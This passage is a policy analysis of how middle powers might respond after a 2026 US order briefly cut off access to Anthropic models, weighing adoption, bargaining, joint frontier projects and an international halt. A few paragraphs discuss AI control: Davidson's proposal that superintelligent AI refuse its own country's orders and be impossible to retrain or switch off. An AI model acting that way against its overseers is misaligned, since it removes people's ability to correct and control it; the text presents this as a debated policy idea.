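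Relations between Anthropic and the American government were also bad. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by putting the company on a supply-chain blacklist. After the order, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote that some things mattered more than "pre-IPO valuation", a dig at Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. Outsiders cannot tell how much this quarrel contributed to the order.

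The Commerce Department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations, but its partners abroad still had no access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks itself, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on rules for these models and later ones. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

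OpenAI faced a milder restriction without any legal order. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number at around 20. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company did this at the government's request, but argues that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and "global partners", among others. On 7 July OpenAI said it would release the model to the public on 9 July.

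Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release its model. A White House official denied this, saying that companies decide when to release their models and need no permission. Both accounts may be true, since a company that has just watched the government shut down its rival's best products might comply with a request it is legally free to refuse. This makes the risk hard for foreign governments to assess, because they could not have predicted the delay from American AI statutes.

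### What governments did next

Britain's first response was reportedly to lobby the White House for an exemption. The Next Web, citing The Telegraph, said that Keir Starmer's government did so over the weekend after the order, and that a source close to Trump saw "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain. The British government denied the report. Ten days after the order, Chandler (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* that Britain and the EU were seeking exemptions. Britain regained access to Fable 5 on the same day as everyone else.

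The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee then used the order to criticise the government's idea of sovereignty as leverage. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, said leverage might not be enough and that Britain could lose access "at the whim of its partners", according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*. The committee wanted a realistic plan for British capabilities in critical areas and blamed a shortage of finance available to growing companies. Ministers would decide whether to fund such a plan, because the committee can only make recommendations.

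Britain lost access again in September, though more narrowly. Bloomberg reported in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* that the White House had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had judged them secure. According to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, AISI said in a letter published that month that no organisation outside the United States had Anthropic's new Mythos 5.1. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

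On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He had lobbied for the change, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When reporters asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was still very confident that British testers would get the latest models.

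In the same speech he announced a task force to protect government systems from rogue AI, and said two pilot projects had used frontier models to find more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in those systems. Andy Burnham, who has since succeeded Starmer as prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that Britain could serve as an "honest broker" for global AI standards. He wants this to be the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

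These British responses are speeches, advice, a task force and a testing arrangement that Washington could end, and none of them is a law. The £500 million fund and the promise of a hardware plan date from April, so neither was a reaction to the order, though ministers now have a better argument for them.

The order heightened an existing fear in the EU that Washington could cut off access to American AI. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) described the order as Washington's first effective use of what some had called a "kill switch". Some European lawmakers repeated the phrase and said the EU had to secure its own AI. Their remarks add political pressure but don't commit any EU funds.

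South Korea's spending plans for 2027 involve far more public money than any of these responses. The June order did not cause all of that spending, because Korea had chosen its national-model teams ten months earlier. The order may have increased the sums, but it is hard to tell without knowing what ministers had planned in May.

### How much a government should infer

The four restrictions differed in whom they affected.

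| Model | Who could not use it | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Everyone | 12 June | 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | All approved users, then all except a set of US organisations | 12 June | Anthropic reported access restored on 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 | Everyone except about 20 approved organisations | 26 June | 9 July |
| Mythos 5.1 | Every organisation outside the United States | September at the latest | Unclear; Anthropic invited security professionals to apply on 6 October |

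A pessimist would first point out that the Commerce Department's letter arrived on a Friday afternoon and the models were gone that night. No ministry can train a model, or even agree a contract for another one, in a few hours, so only preparations made beforehand would have helped. The US government also didn't need a new law to cut off access, whereas Congress had to pass an act in 1946 to end nuclear cooperation with Britain.

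Being an ally also made no visible difference. The order, as Anthropic described it, applied equally to a British doctor and a Chinese intelligence officer. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, which is about as close to indispensable as a foreign institute can get, but British users still lost the model with everyone else. This happened just over six weeks after ministers had set out their plan to make Britain too useful to cut out. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3*, from informationmatters, points out that Britain had no more say in restoring access than in ending it.

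If the order did grow out of a quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon, that is not very comforting to Canada or Japan, which did nothing to cause the order and could not have prevented it. Even a country that avoids provoking Washington can lose access to American models because the US government falls out with the company that makes them.

An optimist would reply that the suspension lasted only 18 days. Americans lost the models too, including companies with far more influence in Washington than any foreign embassy, so the government had an obvious reason to settle the matter quickly. The dispute concerned one way to bypass one product's safeguards, and nobody in the administration said the aim was to hold allies back.

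The damage was also limited because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and hardly any firm could have reorganised its work around the model that quickly. Customers went back to what they had been using the week before, either Claude Opus 4.8 or another company's product. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) also reported that Chinese developers were releasing open-weight models that rivalled Opus 4.8. Open models compared less well in AISI's hacking tests, but even by that measure firms had a reasonable fallback.

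The lack of obvious economic harm is almost no evidence of what would happen if a country lost a model on which its hospitals and banks had come to depend, just as a power cut in a town connected three days earlier would be little evidence of how much electricity matters. But the order is good evidence that the American government is willing to interrupt access. It is now very hard to believe, as a minister reasonably could have before June, that it would never shut off a product sold to hundreds of millions of people, with so much revenue at stake.

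The quarrel with Anthropic can't be the whole explanation either, since the government asked OpenAI for a delay two weeks later and restricted British testers in September. All of these restrictions came after April, when models became much better at hacking. This fits the argument that governments have more reason to withhold models as they become more powerful. Four restrictions in a few months, involving one administration and two companies, don't establish a trend, and a different president might behave differently. But a middle power that judges the risk of a cut-off by the quiet years between 2023 and 2025 will probably underestimate it, especially for the years in which AI improves fastest.

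The order tells us much less about the other three questions. It doesn't show that AI progress will be fast or that falling behind does permanent harm, and the evidence on the gap between the best models and the rest is mixed. Anthropic found that weaker models could do what had alarmed the government. But the law firm Mishcon de Reya judged that no model available from a British developer could compete with Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and that the gap would not close quickly.

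### What a longer or more selective cut-off would add

A longer cut-off would show how well the substitutes work. Suppose foreigners had kept the American models they could still use on 12 June, but had got no new ones. If the length of task that the best models can do doubles every four months, those foreigners would have been limited to tasks about a tenth shorter than the frontier's after 18 days, and about a third as long after six months. (They would really have started a little further back, because they had also lost the newest models.)

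After roughly six months, however, the best open models would have overtaken the ones they were still allowed to use. The gap would then have stopped growing, provided that Chinese companies kept publishing models and the country had enough chips to run them. A year-long cut-off would therefore test Chinese release policy at least as much as American policy. It would also show, as the eighteen-day suspension was too short to do, whether firms could switch models without losing much and whether lost foreign revenue would push American companies to fight the order.

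The 18-day suspension in June is a poor guide to how long a cut-off aimed only at foreigners would last. Much of the pressure to end the June order presumably came from Americans, who lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers after the order to consider whether they needed controls that check users' nationality, and Dean Ball predicted that people would have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models. If companies build such checks, the next order could let Americans keep their access. The United States would then lose only foreign sales, and the cut-off might last much longer.

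Mythos 5.1 gave a small preview of unequal access. Some organisations in the United States had the model while those abroad went without it, and nothing like the uproar of June followed. But few organisations anywhere were eligible for it, so this doesn't show how Washington would treat a bank in Toronto that had paid for a mass-market product. Britain's success in October shows that an ally can negotiate a return to testing new models, which the American companies probably find useful themselves, but permission to test a model for dangers doesn't allow a country's businesses to use it.

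The leverage a middle power might gain from supplying critical technology has still not been properly tested. In June neither the Netherlands nor South Korea got an exemption, but neither is known to have threatened to withhold anything, and the order ended before a shortage of Dutch machines or Korean chips could have hurt anyone. An order that named countries would be the most informative case for a middle power. If Washington exempted the Netherlands because of ASML, or South Korea because American data centres need its memory chips, the British idea of leverage would look much more plausible.

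## Strategies proposed for middle powers and the expectations each requires

Almost everyone who has published a plan for middle powers thinks these countries need good AI. The writers disagree about how good it has to be and whether American companies will keep selling it. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects a more extreme takeoff than most people who advise these governments, but he doesn't recommend that they build their own AI.

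### Adopting at scale

The plan that McDonald and his co-authors published with RUSI in February requires the least progress in AI. They want Britain and Canada to leave AGI to others and use narrower tools on particular problems, such as farm labour, shipyard productivity and access to personalised health care. They add that people will only use tools they trust, so safety work has to accompany deployment from the start. The plan works if models near the frontier are good enough and remain available to buy. AI hardly has to improve, so a government that followed the plan would have little to regret if progress stalled.

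Leicht and Ball expect much greater change from AI, but in their paper for the Foundation for American Innovation they also advise middle powers to concentrate on adapting it. They call this a "generational effort" and leave four large questions open: what contracts and institutions could guarantee access to foreign AI, how to reform public bodies so they can use it, which bottlenecks in the AI economy a country could occupy, and how to support citizens as income moves to owners of capital and to other countries. If governments need a generation to answer these questions, the plan works only if AI takes about as long to change society. A government that expects transformative AI in 2029 needs most of the answers now.

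Leicht offered some answers to the last question in June, according to the summary in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*. He expects firms that combine people with AI to compete against firms that employ almost nobody. He thinks that if the law keeps workers in jobs that AI does better, their employers will fail and the workers will lose their jobs anyway, so he would make it easier to change jobs and would subsidise junior posts. He would raise money through corporate income tax, because a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for, would discourage the adoption he wants. He still expects most treasuries to face a revenue crisis and doesn't see a clean solution.

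Both February papers speak of a race. The Bennett School objects to the word because it implies that one country's gain is another's loss, whereas a Japanese hospital that reads scans faster takes nothing from a Canadian one. The school's essay advises governments to map in detail where they depend on foreign suppliers, instead of treating AI policy as a choice between the United States and China. It recommends supporting open-source models, using public purchasing to build domestic AI firms, and enforcing competition law. Britain has named AI a growth industry but has also signalled a retreat from action against the dominant technology companies, which makes it harder for new British firms to enter the market. The essay calls talk of superintelligence next year fanciful, and its advice fits a world in which AI spreads as slowly as electricity did.

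The Bennett School is right about hospitals, but some public bodies do need AI that keeps pace with the AI other people use. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* gives the example of regulators and courts. People will use AI to write regulatory filings and legal challenges, which could overwhelm a regulator or court with much weaker AI. It would have to keep up with its own country's citizens and companies, whoever made the AI they use.

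Adoption plans also depend on suppliers continuing to sell the models. Four months after the paper with Ball appeared, Leicht (2026) responded to the June order by writing in *The Moonshot* that "no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI".

### Bargaining for access

Leicht's preferred remedy is for middle powers to make themselves hard to cut off. In an earlier essay on bottlenecks, he argues that as intelligence gets cheaper, whatever else an economy needs becomes more valuable. AI depends on Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory chips, and turning its ideas into products takes robots and factories. A country that is good at supplying one of these has something to trade, and he advises it to trade early, because the terms will get worse as AI becomes more important.

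Leicht thinks of AI as a multiplier of industrial and military capacity. If China had twice as many factories as the United States, American AI would have to make each factory twice as productive as Chinese AI does to match China's output. If America's allies contributed as many factories as it has, AI only as good as China's would be enough, so Washington has a reason to share its models with them. The argument fails if AI soon lets the leader build factories faster than its allies can offer them, or gives it a sudden, overwhelming weapon. He thinks neither is certain enough for Washington to count on. The strategy also leaves the middle power with better factories if AI disappoints.

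*Import Imperatives* recommends that governments sign long-term agreements with the main AI developers, covering private firms as well as public bodies. It also calls for them to have independent software for connecting models to important services, so that they can switch models. For national security, they would need some secure data centres of their own. Countries can't stockpile AI as they do oil, so the paper suggests that European allies might keep a developer such as Mistral in business as a joint fallback, as long as they don't force anyone to use it.

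His most concrete idea is to trade computing power for access to AI models. American developers are short of data centres, so a country would help them build a large one quickly and ask in return that any model on sale in the United States also be sold in that country. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years would be a great basis for a deal. He thinks there is a realistic chance that the companies would pay for construction. The government would have to relax some planning and energy rules and defend the site to local voters.

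Leicht would have middle powers make these deals with companies, because agreements with the American government can collapse over unrelated disputes. American negotiators brought food safety standards into talks on Britain's Tech Prosperity Deal last December. Companies aren't entirely reliable either. OpenAI later backed out of its part of the data-centre plans, citing copyright law and energy prices. Still, a developer with contractual obligations and a data centre at risk would have a reason to lobby Washington on its host's behalf.

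Reed objected that the companies would be powerless in a real crisis. He mentioned a Wired report that Anthropic had helped to prompt the June order by giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a Korean company that American officials accused of having ties to China. Leicht replied that the order didn't violate equal access, because Americans lost Fable 5 too. That is true, but an equal-access deal would only protect a Korean firm from having to use worse AI than its American competitors. It would not have kept Fable 5 running or got Mythos 5.1 for British testers. Leicht thinks that to get restricted models, allies would also have to meet American security standards, including on their firms' ties to China.

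The G7 discussed a scheme of this more restricted kind in France between 15 and 17 June, days after the order. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, would use advanced American models to strengthen their cyber-defences. Washington would presumably decide whom to trust, so a country's chances of being included would depend on its existing bargaining power.

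In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj argues that ASML gave Europe almost no leverage in negotiations over export controls and only attracted more American pressure. ASML should be the strongest source of leverage any middle power has, because no other company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, but Washington could retaliate over defence, finance and trade, where it was much stronger.

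Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European-owned digital infrastructure, criticises bargaining for access as a form of dependence. This is a fair description, and Leicht himself speaks of "managed dependency". How strong an objection it is depends on whether a country can do better, and every plan so far for building AI in Europe or Asia relies on American chips. Her criticism is most persuasive about the long run, because a country that spends ten years negotiating for access may have nothing of its own to fall back on when the terms get worse.

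Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also warns against using chip equipment and memory to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation a sensible strategy should avoid. It prefers to make the mutual dependence visible and let both sides draw the conclusion. This is safer than Leicht's approach, but it assumes that decision-makers in Washington will notice this dependence. According to Leicht, in June they had not seriously considered the effect on allies at all.

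A government can also lose a bottleneck by letting a foreign buyer acquire it. Chatham House calls Google's 2014 purchase of the British company DeepMind, for more than $500 million, a cautionary tale. Leicht wants governments to screen such purchases much more strictly, especially of factories. He thinks American investors already understand how valuable factories will become. He also thinks a country that sells a robotics factory for a few billion dollars now could give up its share of the AI economy for decades.

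### Preparing for an extreme takeoff without building

Davidson, at Forethought, proposes a two-stage plan for a world in which American companies develop superintelligence and the United States comes to dominate the world economy. In the first stage, middle powers keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI improves. In the second, they use that leverage to ensure that superintelligent AI refuses to help the United States or China crush them. He thinks success at either stage would be enough.

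Kokotajlo gives only one reason for not recommending that middle powers build their own AI: it seems very hard to catch up with the United States. The faster he expects AI to improve, the stronger this reason becomes. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and industry, plans one major model for around fiscal year 2028 and another for around 2030. Brookings expects the EU's first gigafactories, which are very large AI data centres, to open around mid-2028. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a leading company's programmers is also mid-2028. If he is right, American developers will have automated much of their own work by the time the first gigafactories open.

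A national model would also do little for either stage of Davidson's plan. He thinks that while AI improves, access to American models might be enough to keep middle powers economically relevant, because most of the factories and expertise AI needs are outside the United States. If the United States then becomes overwhelmingly powerful, a British model a year behind the best could not protect Britain, but a limit on what American AI will do might. So a government that came to expect transformative AI in 2029 rather than 2045 could reasonably become less interested in building a model, even though it now thought AI mattered more.

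Davidson proposes that middle powers secure access by hosting data centres, buying a lot of AI and supporting American foreign policy. He also suggests that they invest billions or even trillions of dollars in AI companies in return for guarantees. Leicht disagrees with government shareholdings, because a state that owns part of an AI company has a reason not to regulate it.

Davidson and Brookings also draw opposite lessons from heavy use of a foreign company's AI. Davidson expects that the company would find it costlier to cut off a country that buys more from it. Brookings warns that switching becomes harder as data accumulates in one supplier's system and workers learn its tools. Both effects are probably real. Heavy use gives the company a stronger reason to keep selling, but it also makes an American government threat to cut off access more powerful.

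If cooperation fails, Davidson proposes that middle powers turn to China, the only other source of frontier AI, and ultimately threaten to send it the chips and chip-making equipment they now supply to the United States. He admits that governments are far from considering this. Making this threat would be especially hard for Japan and South Korea, which rely on the United States for protection, and it might convince Washington that they were not safe partners. Later, he would also have middle powers demand the means to destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access.

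One reader suggested that Britain could take over Google DeepMind and the chip designer Arm, both of which are registered there. Britain would get some excellent researchers, if they agreed to stay. But it would still not control Google's American data centres, and it would probably soon lose access to everything else Google sells.

The second stage addresses the risk that a superpower will break a treaty when it no longer needs its allies. If American AI refused to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty, a later president could not simply order it to. The United States could still grow as rich as it liked. Canadians would become relatively poor, but they might be very rich by today's standards and would remain free. Davidson thinks Washington could find this restriction a small sacrifice in exchange for economic cooperation and the safety of its data centres.

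He also makes the best case against this idea. For the promise to bind, the United States would have to be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one or destroy the data centres it ran on. Americans would have to hand political and military power to AI permanently, which many of them might consider insane. To verify the deal, inspectors would have to examine the AI's training and also judge who would win if people, with the help of other AIs, tried to remove it. Developers would also need to know how to make a superintelligent AI reliably follow such a rule, and nobody currently does.

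A modest version of this strategy seems worth pursuing now. Davidson wants middle powers to demand access to the documents that describe how powerful AI in the American government should behave, and to argue that military AI should obey international law. Middle powers would give up little by making these requests, and Davidson, like Leicht, thinks they will have less influence the longer they wait.

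Davidson, who lives in Britain and admits that this biases him, thinks strong middle powers would leave the world less exposed to a failure of the American political system. But having more independent powers could also make wars and reckless competition more likely, which is the main reason some people would prefer a single leader.

### Building a frontier model together

Leicht wrote *The Moonshot* during the weekend of the June order, after writing more than one essay advising middle powers not to build their own AI. He assumes for the sake of argument that the best AI gives its owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and that allies can't rely on the United States to share it. Under those assumptions, any reasonable country would want its own frontier AI, however high the cost. He says readers can take the rest of the essay as a plan or as a demonstration that the idea is absurd.

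In the interview, he guessed that the project would cost about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. That is less than half a percent of the combined output of his ideal members: the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. For comparison, Brookings expects five American technology companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, an average of more than $140 billion each. These countries could afford the project, but they would be borrowing for a speculative venture with no clear customers.

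He thinks waiting six months would add at least $100 billion to the cost, because chips would be harder to get, American companies would be further ahead, and the US government would be more alert to the project. By that estimate, a coalition that starts at the end of 2026 would need at least $600 billion. He expects the cost to rise faster later, reaching around $1 trillion by the time governments have agreed to spend $600 billion.

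Member governments would irrevocably commit their money on the first day so that Washington could not easily persuade them to leave. The money would fund a company that is organised like the American AI developers and hires engineers from them at very high salaries. Each government would appoint one person to liaise between politicians and engineers, and would otherwise leave the company alone. Leicht compares the model to a warplane, which governments buy without expecting a profit.

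He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join, because each still hopes to negotiate a good deal with the United States on its own. That leaves the EU, Canada and Australia as the likely founders. They would have enough money but lack Korean memory chips and Japanese chipmaking equipment, two of the best things the coalition could threaten to withhold.

Leicht expects the United States to fight back. It could impose tariffs, share less intelligence, or reduce its support for European security, including over Ukraine. It could also obstruct the project directly by blocking exports of the chips it needs, which Leicht roughly estimates at 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips. And it could bar the project's engineers from using American AI coding agents, which already write much of the software at frontier AI companies. Without them, the engineers would work much more slowly.

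In reply, the coalition would threaten to limit the chip-making equipment it sends to the United States, or even to sell some to China, unless it could buy chips. Leicht also hopes that Americans won't take the attempt to catch up with them seriously until the chips have arrived, because they have seen many such attempts fail.

Reed suggested a less provocative goal, an open model that stays four months behind the best. Leicht thinks Washington would dislike this too. Any dangerous ability would be available to everyone after four months, and American companies would have only four months to sell each model before a free one undercut it. A follower that did all its own research would also spend almost as much as a leader. One that copied the leaders would need access to their models, which it might lose. A model four months behind also wouldn't solve the problem for a country that fears a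 four-month American lead will grow into a permanent one.

In the interview, Leicht says he isn't yet convinced that middle powers should build their own frontier models, although Reed's introduction describes him as thinking they should. He treats the project as a fallback, which he would support if governments really wanted it and if trading computing power for access had failed, for example because Washington restricted chips even for data centres in allied countries. But then the coalition probably couldn't buy 3 million American chips either, so by the time a middle power clearly needs the project, it may be too late to start.

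The writer guywj proposes that the same coalition first negotiate jointly for access to AI, which would be cheaper than building a model. Dutch chip machines, Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise would each give a country little leverage alone, but together they might secure access for every member. The United States could try to break up this coalition, as it could Leicht's, but the members would find out whether they could hold together before spending $500 billion. If they could, they might still build a model later.

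This order makes sense unless time is very short. If each six months of delay adds $100 billion, a year of negotiating raises the price of building from $500 billion to $700 billion. On cost alone, that year is worthwhile if the negotiations have at least a 29 percent chance of making the project unnecessary. For two years of negotiating, the chance must be at least 44 percent. These thresholds assume that building later would be just as likely to succeed, so a government that expects a fast takeoff should require considerably better odds before it waits.

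### Cheaper coalitions

The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, proposed a much smaller joint effort before India's AI summit in February 2026. Its *Capability club* proposes that the EU work with countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. They would share data centres, look for new ways to develop AI, and offer poorer countries an alternative to American and Chinese systems. Other members could use the EU's gigafactories if they contributed money and shared their own facilities.

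The club is partly a bet that today's methods of building AI will reach their limits and that its members can find better or cheaper ones, perhaps in robotics. France and Germany made a similar bet in November 2025 with their Frontier AI Initiative, which 30 leading researchers support. Leicht objects that searching for new methods also takes a lot of computing power, and that the leading companies have introduced several new methods without losing their lead. If the club found a better method, American companies could also copy it and run it on far more chips, so the club would have to keep it secret or get well ahead before anyone noticed.

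The Oxford Martin School's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic about existing methods. It says European and other middle powers could probably train frontier models in the next few years by combining the computing power they have, plan or could soon obtain, although they would probably need much more investment to keep up. Leicht's figure is higher partly because it includes the cost of keeping up, without which a coalition that matched the best model of 2028 would then fall behind.

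None of the projects under way comes close to the 3 million chips he thinks necessary. In July the EU opened a tender for up to seven gigafactories, which together would have less than a quarter of that number even if each held 100,000 advanced chips. The EU and its members have offered up to €10 billion for them and hope to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 chips, and South Korea's new programme 10,000.

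Brookings recommends that middle powers stop trying to match the United States and instead keep enough choice of suppliers that none can dictate to them. Under what it calls "modular sovereignty", they would pool whatever needs scale, such as large training runs and data centres, but each country would control how it used the results. They would concentrate on AI for power grids, hospitals, railways and defence, where a buyer may care more about who controls the system than about its price. They would also use American and Chinese models wherever these were safe and cheap.

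This would still cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, far more than current European and national funds can provide. Brookings therefore wants governments to commit part of their ordinary purchasing to the coalition's products. EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, so 1 percent would be €20 billion, twice the public money available for gigafactories. Such orders helped Airbus succeed. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had little capital and no single organisation responsible for delivering a product, and it never produced a competitor to the American companies.

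The plan suits a fairly slow transition, in which industrial buyers choose their suppliers over five or ten years and a model due in 2030 is still useful. It would be much less useful if a takeoff began in 2028. It also leaves the coalition dependent on Nvidia, as Brookings acknowledges, and its modest aims may not prevent American hostility. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains that includes Japan, South Korea and the EU. Under the draft, governments could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. It is not publicly known whether the department will send the letter, but the wording could cover a coalition of allies as easily as one led by China.

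### Pressing for a halt

Supporters of an international halt expect AI to be more dangerous than any other group does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that nobody should create superintelligence until researchers have solved critical problems in controlling it. On this view, a successful British or Korean model is no safer than an American one. The agreement would start with the United States and China, and middle powers would mostly follow. The two founders could bring in other countries or suppress their projects, using sanctions if necessary.

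*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, from the group that described the Vassal's Wager, proposes that middle powers lead instead, through a binding agreement among themselves. The agreement doesn't assume that the superpowers will cooperate at first, but they would have to eventually, because they have nearly all the data centres.

The most obvious way to influence them is through chips. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, recognised that countries with a weak position in AI might try to slow it down, for example through the supply chain for computing power. But export controls already keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China. If the Netherlands also withheld them from chipmakers that supply the United States, this would mainly slow the Americans, who would accuse the Dutch of helping China. Because the chips already in data centres would keep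 running, pressure on supply could slow the growth of AI but probably couldn't stop anyone from training the next model.

The superpowers could also press the members of such a coalition one at a time. Heavy penalties for leaving might help hold it together, but a government that depends on American troops might accept them and leave. The coalition would last only if its members believed that superintelligence threatened their survival.

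Leicht argues that a global slowdown would hurt the United States much more than China, because America has staked its strategy on AGI, whereas China would gain time to improve its chip-making and spread the use of AI. He therefore thinks Washington is very unlikely to agree to a slowdown, and China even less likely to offer enough in return. Roussel and colleagues cite a similar argument from the American Enterprise Institute, which pointed out that the head of Alibaba had announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Leicht also finds a ban on superintelligence too vague to put into practice. He prefers to ban AI systems from improving their successors in a closed loop, because that process would move too fast for governments to supervise.

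Davidson would also demand a pause if the United States were on course to dominate everyone, but he expects the United States might refuse. He thinks a pause would have serious downsides if the risk of losing control of AI is low, and would only gain time in any case. Extra time is more valuable to a middle power than he implies, because nearly every other plan here needs several years to work. But negotiating an agreement also takes time, and some advances in AI could make compliance impossible to verify.

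Supporters of a halt have public opinion on their side. Roussel and his co-authors cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. Some of the people building frontier AI are worried too. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that at a private meeting of AI policy specialists in Ottawa in June, one participant said staff at several American companies wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate". Another said that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause, and that Canada would need a coalition first.

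Governments have so far agreed on much less than a halt. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, issued a joint statement calling for measures to control frontier models, which Britain did not sign. In November, countries including Canada, France, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, as did companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut down systems when something goes wrong. But BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed.

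The Paris call is voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that such agreements won't work without regulators to follow them up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). Canada was also funding AI of its own. A few weeks before it signed, Carney had announced a C$1.6 billion investment in Cohere, another company that backed the call.

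## Choosing under uncertainty: when to adopt, when to build and how to hedge

A government has to set its AI budget before it knows how fast AI will improve or whether the country will keep access to the best models. It can still work out which measures would help in most circumstances, and how likely the worst outcome would have to be to justify the price of building its own frontier model.

### Four scenarios

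The Carnegie Endowment article by Winter-Levy and two colleagues sorts possible futures by how fast the frontier advances and how large the frontier premium is. They call the future with fast progress and a large premium "Chokepoint World". In it, one company or a small group of companies makes AI that others can't easily copy, because performance depends on huge amounts of computing power and the developers have learned to block distillation and protect their methods. The United States keeps its lead in chips, so China falls further behind too. As models become much better at hacking and warfare, American security agencies push to limit who gets them. Allies may negotiate access for some of their government agencies, but the general public gets much less.

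The other three scenarios are "Adopt for Advantage" (slow progress, small premium), "Transform or Die" (fast progress, small premium) and "Tiered Access" (slow progress, large premium). The table gives a suitable strategy for each combination. Only the advice for Chokepoint World is Carnegie's; the rest follows from the evidence on open models, access and uptake.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
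|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Spread the use of AI widely, with open-weight models as the fallback | Secure access through contracts and bargaining, with time to build if that fails |
| Fast progress | Adopt as quickly as institutions can manage, and keep enough chips to run open-weight models | Hold a position in the AI supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut the country off |

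A fixed time lag behind the frontier means a larger capability gap when progress is faster, so a scenario that combines fast progress with a small premium on having the best model may not last. A country can also be in two scenarios at once, because only some of its public bodies need the best model.

Winter-Levy and his colleagues think supply-chain leverage is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. Where the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to keep their options open, gather information and hedge against the most dangerous futures. They also warn against waiting for certainty, and cite Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s and China's in electric vehicles in the 2010s as big bets that succeeded. But these are two of the most successful industrial policies in history, so they are little evidence of how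 often such bets succeed. Japan's government began its Fifth Generation computer project in 1982, hoping to lead the world in AI, and ended it ten years later without achieving that goal.

Leverage can be useful in every scenario and still not be enough in any of them. The Netherlands, for example, holds the strongest position in the supply chain but, as guywj argues, has gained very little from it so far.

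### A break-even calculation

Suppose a group of middle powers is deciding whether to build a frontier model together. The project is worth its cost if

p × q × L > C

Here p is the chance of a world in which countries without a frontier model suffer a permanent loss, q is the added chance that the project prevents that loss, L is the size of the loss, and C is the cost of the project. Leicht roughly estimates C at $500 billion over four years. If L is $20 trillion and q is 10 percent, the project is worth its cost only if p is more than 25 percent. If q is 30 percent, p needs to be only a little over 8 percent.

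These figures are illustrative, and L in particular is a guess. The EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea together produce roughly $35 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a $20 trillion loss would equal losing about 1.7 percent of their present income every year forever, which is small for an event that people describe as falling behind for good. A $100 trillion loss would equal about 9 percent.

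C is probably too low as well, because it leaves out retaliation. Brookings expects that Washington might attach conditions to licences for advanced GPUs, tighten the rules on their use in cloud contracts, impose tariffs on chips, or use security relationships to discourage countries from joining. If retaliation cost the members half a percent of their output for four years, it would add $700 billion to C, more than the cost of the project itself.

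Forgone adoption is another cost, but it is easy to double-count. C already includes the $500 billion, so a government should add only the benefits that adoption would have brought beyond that amount. If spending $500 billion on adoption would have brought $750 billion in benefits, the extra cost is $250 billion. With retaliation, the total comes to $1.45 trillion.

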